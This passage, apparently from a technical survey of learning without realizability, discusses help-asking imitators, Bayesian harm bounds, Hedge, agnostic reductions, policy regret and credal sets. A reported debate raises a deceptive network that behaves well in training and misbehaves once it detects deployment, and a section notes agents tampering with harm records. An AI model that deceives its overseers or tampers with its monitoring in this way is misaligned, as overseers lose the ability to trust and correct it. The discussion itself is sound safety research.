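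If the true policy has prior weight w, it stays among the serious ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability of its own than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probability of asking shrinks over time, since the expected sum of its cubes is at most

|A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions. This limit is finite but can be enormous. With two actions, a prior weight of 1/1,000 and an α of 1/100,000, which keeps the risk of losing the true policy to 1%, it is about 5 × 10^19. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved.

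The imitator did far better in a toy example, in which a travel agent chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients. For every client and feature, the agent asks for the feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible policies, and the class included the agent's policy by design. A client leaves after receiving strong evidence that someone has the probabilities wrong. Over 32,768 steps, about three eighths of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

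The last theorem shows that an event the demonstrator would almost never cause also remains unlikely under the imitator, provided that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chooses it and the true policy stays among those to which the imitator gives serious weight. The bound on the event's probability weakens as the run gets longer, and it falls slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator.

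All this depends on the true policy being among those the imitator compares. Like the KWIK learner, the imitator updates only on rounds in which it asked. If every serious policy is wrong about the same situation in the same way, the imitator acts without asking and gets no correction. Cohen and colleagues accept that realizability is infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They find it plausible that the imitator would still avoid bad events if the best approximation in the class avoids them, but do not prove it.

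Readers of the paper argued online about whether the method could work with neural networks. One critic objected that ordinary training produces a single network, roughly comparable to the most probable hypothesis, while the imitator needs a list of the top hypotheses. Training several networks from different random starting points might produce such a list, but the critic expected their behaviour to be highly correlated. The critic worried most about a deceptive network, which behaves well in training but misbehaves once some cue reveals that training is over.

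A defender of the approach suggested training a predictor on many synthetic worlds drawn from a simplicity prior, and rewarding it for answering only when it can be confident. In the Bayesian setting, realizability means that guarantees weaken only by an amount that depends on the true world's prior weight, so one can reason as if the real world were another draw from that prior, with no cue to distinguish it from the training worlds. The critic replied that a competitive system would need real text, which reveals details such as the current year. The defender answered that this objection amounts to denying realizability, so the method's main weakness is that assumption, not the difference between Bayesian learning and neural networks. The critic agreed, given this definition of realizability, but doubted that the assumption has much practical use.

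This exchange does not fully answer the critic's first objection. The imitator's protection comes from comparing the true policy with rival policies, so a learner that keeps only one hypothesis lacks it, even if the class it searched contained the truth.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar rule to decide whether an agent's proposed action is too dangerous. They compare the hypotheses, which they call theories, to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The average of the members' estimates may understate the risk if the member who is right is in the minority, but the highest estimate cannot, because the correct estimate is one of those considered.

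Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to keep far-fetched theories from each being able to block an action. For i.i.d. data, they pick the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

The bounds for other data use the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If α is smaller than δ times that prior weight, the true theory stays on a list of serious theories like the one in the imitation paper, and the highest estimate on the list is an upper bound on the real risk. A simpler bound, without the list, divides the largest product of posterior weight and harm by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With a prior weight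 of 1/1,000 and δ at 5%, this multiplies the largest product by 20,000, so the bound will often exceed 1 and rule out no level of risk.

They tested these rules on a slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. Each arm has ten known features, and the agent must learn which of 1,024 possible vectors determines the average payouts. With a small α, the list was long and the rules blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, the rules rarely blocked an action and the machine often exploded. The true vector was always among the 1,024, so the experiment tests how cautious the rules are but not how well they work when the true theory is missing.

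The list of theories can protect against one kind of ambiguity that data do not resolve. One theory may predict whether harm occurs, and another whether the system records harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works. With a small enough α, both probably stay on the list. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the rule can block the first attempt to tamper.

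Realizability requires more here than it does for the imitator, because a theory has to describe everything the agent observes. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are i.i.d., the posterior settles on the closest theories, as in Berk's result. This provides a substitute for the convergence result but not for the bound on harm. Suppose the odds from the lottery ticket example apply to harm, so an action causes harm once in 1,000 times and the only two theories put the figure at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The posterior again settles on the lower figure, so the rule's estimate starts out more cautious but eventually falls to a tenth of the true risk. More data therefore make the estimate less safe. Bengio and colleagues list bounds that need only partial explanations as an open problem, partly because such bounds might not require any theory to be right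 about everything.

### Asking for help before a catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action or at least the one the mentor would take. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only by asking.

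To learn anything about inputs it has not asked about, the agent needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. This means that using the mentor's action for one input on another lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant L. They prove that even under this assumption, if the agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret tends to 1, so in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

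The proof divides the inputs, numbers from 0 to 1, into many small sections and chooses the right action in each one independently. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, so it can only guess there, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only about 1 in 40,000, but together these risks reduce the probability of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

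The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is also enough if the adversary must draw each input from a distribution it chooses, and that distribution is not too concentrated. Both conditions assume realizability for the mentor's policy, but the class may be uncountable and the agent needs no model of the world.

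The algorithm runs a version of Hedge on a finite approximation of the class and updates it with the mentor's answers to questions asked at random times. Before taking the action that Hedge proposes, the agent checks whether the mentor has ever taken that action on a similar input, and asks the mentor if not. Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the similarity check limits the loss from each departure. Over T rounds with n-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds, these are 0.01 and 100,000 when n is 1. When n is 10, they are about 0.5 and 720,000, so the agent would still ask in most rounds.

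The similarity check does not depend on the policy class, and it would catch the mistake in the bar example. Suppose the mentor calls a bouncer on nights when a fight is coming, and did so on the night *a* came alone. When *b* comes alone, every surviving hypothesis recommends not calling one. But the agent has never seen the mentor choose not to call a bouncer, on a similar night or any other, so it asks the mentor.

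If the mentor's policy is outside the class, the check still limits the loss from each departure, but Hedge may depart from the mentor in a fixed share of rounds forever. With the algorithm's usual settings, the bound on total loss then grows with T instead of shrinking. The check also needs a measure of similarity under which similar inputs call for similar actions. In the bar, one extra patron can turn a peaceful night into a fight, so comparing lists of who is present works poorly unless the agent treats almost every new group as unfamiliar.

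## Competing with the best available hypothesis

A learner that has to label every input cannot fall back on "I don't know", but it can set itself an easier goal than finding the truth. In agnostic learning, the goal is to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, whatever produced the data. David Haussler extended PAC learning in this way in 1992, and Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie developed the idea under its present name in 1994. As Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021) define it in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, an agnostic learner must, for every distribution over inputs and labels, output with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis h that satisfies

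error(h) ≤ OPT + ε

where OPT is the lowest error in the class. For the cut-off learner facing the interval, OPT is 20%, so with ε at 1% the learner may be wrong on up to 21% of numbers.

OPT is the approximation error and ε limits the estimation error, so more data reduce only the second. The learner can lower OPT by choosing a larger class, but then it needs more examples to find a good hypothesis. Suppose the best of 1,000 hypotheses is wrong on 10% of inputs and the best of 2^20 is wrong on 5%. With 400 examples and δ = 0.01, the earlier bound for picking the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes guarantees an error of at most about 35% with the small class and 36% with the large one. With 10,000 examples, the guarantees are about 15% and 11%. The small class has the better guarantee until the learner has about 620 examples.

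The number of examples still grows as 1/ε², and no method can avoid this in general. Suppose the class has two hypotheses, "always 1" and "always 0", and each label is a coin toss that lands 1 with probability either 50.5% or 49.5%. The wrong choice adds one percentage point of error. Any learner needs about 54,000 tosses to choose correctly 99% of the time, because with fewer, chance too often puts the less likely label ahead. Halving the gap between the two probabilities would quadruple that number. If the problem were realizable, every label would be the same and one example would be enough to choose correctly.

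### Hedge

When no hypothesis is perfect, an online learner can replace halving with Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s:

1. Give each of the N hypotheses a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and predict its label.
3. After seeing the true label, multiply the weight of every hypothesis that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.

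The analysis tracks the total weight W, much as the analysis of halving tracks the size of the version space. Let p be the share of the weight on hypotheses that are wrong in a given round, which is also the learner's probability of a mistake. The round multiplies W by 1 − p + p · e^(−η). By Hoeffding's lemma, a companion to the inequality used earlier, this factor is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). Over T rounds the values of p add up to the learner's expected number of mistakes, M, so at the end

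W ≤ N · e^(−ηM + η²T/8)

The best hypothesis, with M* mistakes, still has a weight of e^(−ηM*), and W cannot be smaller than that. This step replaces the one in which halving relied on the true hypothesis surviving. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

M − M* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the learner slow to abandon bad hypotheses, and a large one makes it overreact to chance. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound on the expected regret is then

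M − M* ≤ √((T/2) · ln N)

For 2^20 hypotheses and a million rounds, η is about 0.0105, so each mistake reduces a hypothesis's weight by about 1%. The bound allows about 2,630 extra mistakes in expectation. If the best hypothesis is wrong 200,000 times, Hedge is wrong at most about 202,630 times on average. The earlier lower bound for a Littlestone dimension of 20 was about 1,580 extra mistakes, so no method could improve on Hedge by much.

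The weights are a Gibbs posterior. The user would otherwise have to choose the scale η for the losses, but here the regret bound gives a value for it. To use that value, the learner has to know T in advance or adjust η as it goes.

Hedge has to randomise because if a learner predicts by a fixed rule, an adversary can always declare the opposite label and make it wrong in every round. Either "always 1" or "always 0" would be right in at least half of those rounds. Sharma and Murthy rule this out by requiring the adversary to choose the label before the learner predicts. The adversary may know Hedge's probabilities when it chooses, but not the result of the random draw.

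The extra mistakes also depend on how badly the class fits. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) reports that if some hypothesis makes at most k mistakes, the best achievable expected regret is of order √(kL) + L, where L is the Littlestone dimension. If L is 20 and constants are ignored, the regret is 20 for k = 0, about 65 for k = 100 and about 2,020 for k = 200,000. A few slips by the clerk therefore add little to a well-designed learner's regret.

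### Turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one

A class that is learnable under realizability is usually also learnable without it. Hopkins and colleagues prove this for PAC learning with a three-step procedure. The learner first draws unlabelled inputs. It then runs a realizable learner on them once for each way the class could label them, which gives a list of candidate hypotheses. Finally, it draws a fresh labelled sample and picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes on it.

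For example, suppose the cut-off learner draws ten different numbers when the target is the interval. Cut-offs can label ten numbers in only 11 ways, so the list has 11 candidates. One of these labellings is the one the cut-off at 70 would give. Given that labelling, the realizable learner returns a cut-off that is probably near 70, even though the true labels are different. With enough inputs, some candidate has error within ε/2 of the best hypothesis, and a large enough labelled sample lets the learner choose from the list while adding at most another ε/2 of error. For a class with VC dimension d, the labelled sample has to grow roughly as d/ε², the same rate as in the standard analysis.

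The procedure also works in cases where picking any rule that best fits the sample fails. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from an interval, and the class contains the rule "always 1" and every rule that assigns 1 only to a finite list of numbers. Under realizability, one example is enough to learn this class. If its label is 1, the learner outputs "always 1". If its label is 0, the learner outputs "always 0", which is wrong only on a finite list that has probability zero. But if "always 1" is the target, a rule that lists exactly the numbers in the sample also fits perfectly and is wrong on almost every new input. The three-step procedure cannot output that rule because it chooses only between "always 1" and "always 0". *Stability is Stable* (2023) extends the method to private learning, which limits how much the output may depend on any one example.

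Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz published a similar reduction for online learning in 2009. It starts with a learner that makes at most M mistakes on any realizable sequence. Let h* be the best hypothesis for the actual sequence. If the learner saw h*'s labels instead of the true ones, its predictions would differ from them at most M times. Nobody knows h*'s labels in advance, but since there are only two possible labels, they follow from the learner's predictions and the list of rounds in which those predictions differ from h*'s.

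The reduction therefore sets up one "expert" for every set of at most M rounds. Each expert runs its own copy of the realizable learner, reverses the copy's prediction in the chosen rounds, and feeds the result back to the copy as if it were the true label. One expert has the right set of rounds and reproduces h* exactly. Hedge, run over all the experts, does nearly as well as that one.

If M is 20 and there are a million rounds, the reduction uses about 4 × 10^101 experts. Hedge's regret bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, so it is still about 10,800. Running Hedge directly on the 2^20 hypotheses gives a better bound of 2,630. The reduction is therefore useful mainly for infinite classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, where the direct method gives no bound. Noga Alon and colleagues later showed that the best regret over T rounds for a class of Littlestone dimension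 L is of order √(T · L).

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) uses a variant of the reduction for a problem in which an adversary may alter each input before the learner sees it. The learner labels the altered input and then sees the original input with its true label. A hypothesis counts as right in a round only if it gives the true label to every altered input the adversary could have produced. If the adversary may move a number by up to one unit, the cut-off at 70 counts as wrong on numbers within about one unit of 70, even when the true labels come from that same cut-off. The problem can therefore be unrealizable even when the target is in the class.

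The proof trains copies of a realizable learner on parts of the sequence. The rounds that the best hypothesis gets right form a realizable sequence, so the learner would make at most L mistakes on them, where L is a version of the Littlestone dimension that allows for the alterations. If the learner updates only after mistakes, it needs to train only on the rounds where it makes them. Some copy, trained on at most L rounds, therefore makes at most L mistakes where the best hypothesis is right. The best hypothesis is wrong in all the other rounds, so this copy makes at most L more mistakes than the best hypothesis overall. Ashkezari runs Hedge over one copy for each possible set of at most L rounds, which gives a regret of order √(T · L · log T). No learner can get below order √(T · L).

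### Few examples but much computation

These reductions need few extra examples, but a bounded learner may be unable to run them. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is inherently inefficient, and that any general reduction must be inefficient too unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They illustrate this with halfspaces, rules that draw a flat boundary through the space of inputs and assign 1 to everything on one side.

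If some halfspace fits all the examples, each example gives a linear constraint on the boundary, and linear programming quickly finds a boundary that meets them all. If none fits, the learner has to decide which examples to get wrong. With 100 examples and 10 permitted mistakes, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose them. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, and independently Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra, proved in 2006 that even when some halfspace labels 99% of the examples correctly, finding one that labels 51% correctly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP.

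That result applies to learners that must output a halfspace. It might not hold for learners that can output other kinds of rules, but Hopkins and colleagues note that an efficient reduction for all classes would still break standard assumptions in cryptography.

The online reduction requires a lot of computation for two reasons. It has an enormous number of experts, and its usual base learner, Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, has to compute Littlestone dimensions, which is itself intractable. Attias and colleagues reduce the number of experts by having the learner check at every step whether any hypothesis in the class could have produced an expert's labels so far, and drop the expert if none could. Cut-offs can label a million different numbers in only 1,000,001 ways, so at most that many of the 10^101 experts' histories survive.

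To address the second problem, they replace Littlestone's algorithm with a learner that also works by asking which labellings are possible. Its mistake bound can grow exponentially with the Littlestone dimension, which makes the regret larger. The number of questions is of order T^(d+1), where d is the VC dimension. For cut-offs over a million rounds, that is about 10^12 questions. No learner can keep regret low on every class with very few questions. If it asks only Q questions, with Q well below √T, its regret must be of order T/Q on some classes, even if each answer names the best-fitting hypothesis. With 100 questions in a million rounds, that is about 10,000 extra mistakes, ignoring constants.

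### When earlier actions change later losses

These guarantees are relative to the best hypothesis in the class, so a learner with low regret can still perform poorly when that hypothesis is poor. For a learner whose actions affect the world, low regret can be uninformative even when the class contains an excellent strategy.

Ordinary regret asks how a fixed action would have done against the losses that actually occurred. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that this comparison is inadequate when the adversary responds to the learner, since a different action would have led to different losses. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's total loss with the loss it would have had if it had taken the same action from the start and the adversary had responded to that:

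policy regret = Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_t) − min over a of Σ f_t(a, …, a)

where f_t is the loss in round t, given all the actions up to then.

Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, with losses measured in years of prison. Each player gets one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets none and the other gets three. A learner that always defects gets no years in the first round and two in each of the other 99, for a total of 198. Defecting was the best response to every move its opponent actually made, so its ordinary regret is zero. But if it had always cooperated, tit for tat would have cooperated too, and its total would have been 100 years, so its policy regret is 98.

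*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) makes the stronger claim that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adversary that adapts. If the adversary remembers only the last m actions, a learner can solve the problem by repeating each action for a block of rounds much longer than m. Against tit for tat, for instance, only the first round of each block depends on the block before. The learner gets about one year in prison per round in blocks of cooperation and about two in blocks of defection, so it learns to cooperate. It learns more slowly, however, because a whole block counts as one trial.

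Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against an adversary with unlimited memory. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Suppose the learner must choose between two doors. Behind one, every later action has a loss of 1, and behind the other, every later action has a loss of 0. The learner cannot tell the doors apart, so half the time it chooses the wrong one and loses 1 in every later round. Its ordinary regret is still almost zero, because all actions behind the bad door are equally bad, so a bound on ordinary regret does not protect the learner from an error it cannot undo. The traps that limit Thompson sampling have the same structure, as do the catastrophes for which Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor.

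### Small errors that grow

A slightly false model often predicts almost as well as a true one, but when it is used to choose actions, the error can grow with the number of features in the model.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study a learner that must find a good action among k. Each action has d known features, and its reward is within ε of a weighted sum of them. If the weighted sum were exact, d well-chosen trials would reveal every reward. Even when ε is small, the learner may have to try nearly all the actions.

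The proof uses the same nearly perpendicular directions that made the agnostic KWIK learner fail. Each action has one of these directions as its features, and one action has a reward of 1 while all the others have 0. A linear model whose weights are the good action's features predicts 1 for that action and at most ε for any other, so it is accurate to within ε everywhere. But trying a bad action rules out only that action. For a million actions and an ε of 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough, and the learner needs about 500,000 trials on average to find the good action.

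The learner needs far fewer trials if it accepts a larger error. Lattimore and colleagues show how to choose a small set of actions to try, fit a weighted sum of the features to their rewards, and pick the action with the highest predicted reward. With d features, the chosen action is worse than the best by at most about 2ε(1 + √(2d)). For 50 features and an ε of 0.001, this bound is 0.022, and a few hundred trials are enough however many actions there are. The √d arises because the prediction for an untried action combines the measured rewards, and their errors can add up.

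When the learner also has to earn rewards over n rounds, its regret contains a term of order εn√d, ignoring logarithms, so its average regret per round never falls to zero.

No such factor appears in ordinary supervised learning, where the average squared error is of order d/n + ε² and n is the number of examples. The ε² term, which comes from the error in the model, does not grow with d. This is because a supervised learner is tested on inputs from the same distribution as its training data, while a learner that acts chooses the action with the highest prediction, and that prediction may be high because the model is wrong about that action.

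Errors can grow further over a sequence of actions. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that takes H actions and has d features that predict the long-run value of every action under every policy. If the predictions may be off by about √(H/d), the agent may need a number of attempts that is exponential in H. This holds even if the world has no randomness and the agent knows everything about it except the rewards. For example, 20 yes-or-no choices lead to about a million possible endings, and only one of them may have a reward.

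Du and colleagues also prove that an agent may need exponentially many attempts to find the best possible policy, even when its class contains that policy. This holds even if a linear rule based on the features gives the optimal action in every state, with a clear margin, because a failed attempt gives little information about the other policies.

*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) replies that the construction relies on uninformative features, and that an agent can learn efficiently when features are informative enough. Du and colleagues maintain that their examples are not pathological, since almost all ways of assigning features lead to a hard problem of this kind. The two claims are compatible. The hard cases arise only when the error is large relative to 1/√d, so a sufficiently accurate model avoids them, but a learner with many features may need more accuracy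 than it can reach or check.

For reinforcement learning with a simulator that the learner can set to any state, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the learned policy is worse than optimal by at most order ε√d/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the model's approximation error, d is the number of features, and γ is the factor that discounts reward at each later step. If γ is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100. With 50 features and an ε of 0.001, the bound allows a loss of about 70, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is very weak even for a model that is accurate to a thousandth.

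### Learning a model where the agent will use it

Part of the difficulty is that an agent collects data in one set of situations and acts in another. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) addresses this problem for an agent that learns a model of a physical system and plans with it. The paper does not assume that any model in the agent's class is true.

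They first analyse the usual "batch" approach, in which the agent collects data once, fits the best model and plans with it. Suppose it plans perfectly and has plenty of data. Its extra cost, compared with any rival policy, is at most

½ · (c(learned policy) + c(rival policy)) · s · e

Here e is the average error of the best model on the training data. The factor c measures how much more often a policy visits some situation than that situation appears in the training data, and s converts model errors into costs. When γ is 0.99, s is 9,900 times the range of costs in a single step.

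The main risk comes from the term for the learned policy, because nobody knows what that policy will be until the agent has fitted the model. If the data rarely cover some region, the model may wrongly predict good results there, and planning then sends the agent there. For example, a helicopter's model may fit an expert's flights well but be useless once the helicopter drifts from the expert's path.

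Ross and Bagnell's alternative, an extension of an algorithm called DAgger, repeats the process. In each round, half of the new data come from a fixed exploration distribution and the other half from running the current policy. The agent refits its model to all the data so far, using any online learner with low regret, and plans again. The extra cost of the best policy found is then at most

c(rival policy) · s · (e + r)

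where e is now the error of the best model on all the data collected and r is the online learner's average regret, which tends to zero. The term for the learned policy has gone, because the agent has tested its model where that policy leads. This doesn't ensure success. If no model in the class fits the combined data, e stays large, but the agent can see that it needs a better class. With the batch approach, the model can fit its training data well and the policy can still fail.

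The even split matters. Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist, whose hypotheses are all false, eventually charges $10 in only one period out of 36, so sales at that price have little influence on its beliefs. Suppose it instead chose its price by a coin toss in half of all periods and charged $2 in the rest. The closest hypothesis would then be a = 40 and b = 3.5, which predicts revenue of $66 at $2 and $50 at $10. This hypothesis is still false, but it leads the monopolist to choose the better price and keep choosing it.

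Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. In one task, it had to learn to hover despite noise, using a linear model. In one version, the controls took effect one step late, which a model based only on the current state cannot represent. The iterative method learned a good policy with all three ways of exploring they tried, while the batch method did so with only one in each version. The iterative method eventually also beat the expert, a controller designed from a linear approximation to the true system. It did better on a harder manoeuvre too, in which the helicopter circles a point with its nose towards the centre. The results come from a simulator, and the method still needs exploration data that cover the situations a good policy would visit.

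### Learning a policy without assuming a good one

An agent can also search a class for the best policy without using a model. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, asks when this is possible without assuming that the class contains an optimal policy. According to Li, earlier work used realizability mainly to control how errors grow over a sequence of actions. Many of those results need a stronger condition, Bellman completeness, which roughly requires that the class also contain the result of looking one step ahead from any of its value estimates. Adding even one function to a class can destroy completeness, though it can never destroy realizability.

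In supervised learning, one labelled example shows how every hypothesis would have done on that input, which is why the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. One run of a policy shows only how policies that take the same actions would have done. With A actions, H steps, S states and a class of |Π| policies, the number of samples needed in the worst case is of order

min(A^H, |Π|, S · A) / ε²

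For two actions, 20 steps, 2^20 policies and a very large number of states, this is about a million divided by ε², compared with a bound of about 38 divided by ε² for picking the best of 2^20 classifiers.

Some policy classes are much easier, and Li measures this with a quantity called spanning capacity. In a world without randomness, the policies in a class can reach a certain number of combinations of state and action at each step. The spanning capacity is the largest such number over all steps and all such worlds. For example, suppose a class contains every policy that takes action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. With 1,000 states at each of 20 steps, the class has 20,000 policies, but its spanning capacity is only 21, because in any such world a policy either follows the path of always taking action 0 or leaves it at one of the 20 steps.

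Li proves that if the agent has a simulator that can return to earlier states, spanning capacity determines the number of samples needed, up to less important factors. If the agent must start every attempt from the beginning, a small spanning capacity is not enough for efficient learning, but Li shows that it is enough when the class meets a further condition.

Even with help from an expert, an agent still needs realizability. Suppose the agent can ask an expert for the long-run value of any action in any state. If the expert's policy is in the agent's class, the number of samples needed grows with the numbers of actions and steps, but only logarithmically with the size of the class. If the expert's policy is outside the class, the number needed may be at least proportional to the spanning capacity, which can be exponential in the number of steps. The expert's answers are equally accurate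 in both cases, but in the second the agent cannot act on them with the policies it has.

Li's most positive agnostic result requires the most control over the environment. It concerns worlds with a small number of hidden states, where each observation, however detailed, can come from only one of them. The agent can learn efficiently if it can start from a wide range of situations and return to any state it has already seen. Neither ability is enough on its own, and an agent learning without a simulator rarely has both.

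## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Agnostic learners don't assume that one of their hypotheses is true, which puts them at a serious disadvantage when they have to act. Another approach keeps the assumption but uses hypotheses that leave most of the world undescribed. Because these hypotheses claim less, they have fewer ways to be false, and a learner with little memory may be able to store a true one.

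### A small hypothesis that is true

One hypothesis about an endless sequence of bits is that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no claim about the rest. As a state of belief, this is a credal set containing every probability distribution over sequences in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. In one of these distributions the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses, in another they are all 1, and in others they follow rules that no computer could carry out. The set is infinite, but the learner can store it in a line of text because the members do not have to be listed.

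Suppose the odd-numbered bits record, for every computer program in turn, whether it eventually stops. No computable source produces this sequence, so even Solomonoff's class omits the true source. The hypothesis about the even-numbered bits is still true, and it would remain true if the odd-numbered bits came from a source like Putnam's, built to defeat the learner.

A Bayesian might seek the same benefit by filling the gap with a guess, such as fair coin tosses for the odd-numbered bits, but Bayes' law then scores the guess along with the rest of the hypothesis. Suppose the odd-numbered bits alternate between 0 and 1. A rival hypothesis gives the correct odd-numbered bit a probability of 0.99, but gives each even-numbered bit only a 0.6 chance of being 0. On each pair of bits, the hypothesis with the coin-toss guess loses 0.69 nats and the rival loses 0.52. After 100 pairs, the odds have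 moved by a factor of about 30 million towards the rival. The learner now gives the next even-numbered bit a 40% chance of being 1, although every even-numbered bit it has seen was 0. A third hypothesis could combine the accurate parts of both, but a bounded learner can't store every combination, and it can't store a true one if the odd-numbered bits are uncomputable.

Partial hypotheses also differ from approximate ones. Appel and Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that guarantees for approximately true models typically require a good approximation everywhere, while realistic approximations are often good only in particular regions. A partial hypothesis can describe one region exactly and leave the others unspecified.

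### Choosing by the worst case

A credal set does not give an action a single expected payoff, so the learner needs a new rule for choosing. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduces one using two urns from Ellsberg's work. The first urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the second contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Each bet names an urn and a colour, and pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. People usually value red and black equally within each urn, but they value both bets on the second urn less than those on the first. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if money has constant value, any such probability makes the red and black bets worth $100 together, just as they are for the first urn.

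The alternative is to value each action by its worst case over the credal set C:

value of a = min over P in C of E_P[payoff of a]

The learner then picks the action with the highest value. If C allows any chance of red between 40% and 60% for the second urn, each bet on that urn is worth $40, compared with $50 for a bet on the first. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule, called maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences in 1989. One of their axioms is that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. A learner that tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Mixing the two bets therefore raises their value from $40 to $50, whereas a Bayesian never gains by randomising in this way.

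In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) trace the name "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who used it for sets that are closed and convex, so that a mixture of two members is also a member. This restriction does not affect the rule, because adding mixtures to a set never lowers its worst case.

The rule also lets both players in matching pennies hold true beliefs. Suppose each player's only hypothesis is that the other may do anything. A player that settles on heads could lose every round, but one that tosses a fair coin wins half the time on average against any opponent that cannot see the toss. Both players therefore toss coins, which is the equilibrium, and they need no reflective oracle to reach it. But neither would exploit an opponent that always played heads. To do that, a player needs more specific hypotheses and a way to learn which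 of them are true.

### Learning with incomplete models

Vanessa Kosoy's earlier paper *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) gives such a method. Its hypotheses are "incomplete models", which assign probabilities to some things and leave others open. The main theorem is a counterpart to Blackwell and Dubins's merging of opinions, with a weaker sense of convergence. If the true source satisfies one of a countable list of incomplete models, the learner's forecasts converge to that model.

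The method treats forecasts as betting odds. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets are sure to be profitable if the model is true. For example, suppose 1,000 gamblers begin with equal shares of a total wealth of 1. One of them bets everything on 0 at each even-numbered bit and sits out the rest. When the forecast gives 0 a probability of p, this gambler's wealth grows by a factor of 1/p. The forecaster sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whichever bit comes next, so no gambler can ever own more than 1:

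(1/1000) · 1/(p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · …) ≤ 1

Taking logarithms shows that the forecaster's total log loss on even-numbered bits is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, however long the sequence. This is the log-loss bound for mixtures, except that it counts only the bits that the hypothesis describes, so it holds even if losses on the odd-numbered bits are large.

Appel and Kosoy use a similar market to support decisions, and they add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the forecasts overestimate rewards. They need it because a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the hypothesis is that an action earns at least 0.7, and the action earns 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, so the bettor for that hypothesis cannot profit from the error. An agent that relied on the forecast might keep choosing an action that always earns less than forecast.

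### Updating without abandoning a plan

A learner with a credal set also has to decide how to update it after an observation. The obvious method, applying Bayes' law to each distribution separately, can make the learner abandon a good plan.

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball and tells the learner whether it is yellow. If it is, the learner receives $90. If not, the learner guesses red or black and receives $90 for a correct guess. Before the draw, planning to guess black has an expected payoff of $60, because it pays on all 60 black and yellow balls, whatever the mix. Planning to guess red could pay on as few as 30 balls, for an expected payoff of $30 in the worst case, so the learner plans to guess black.

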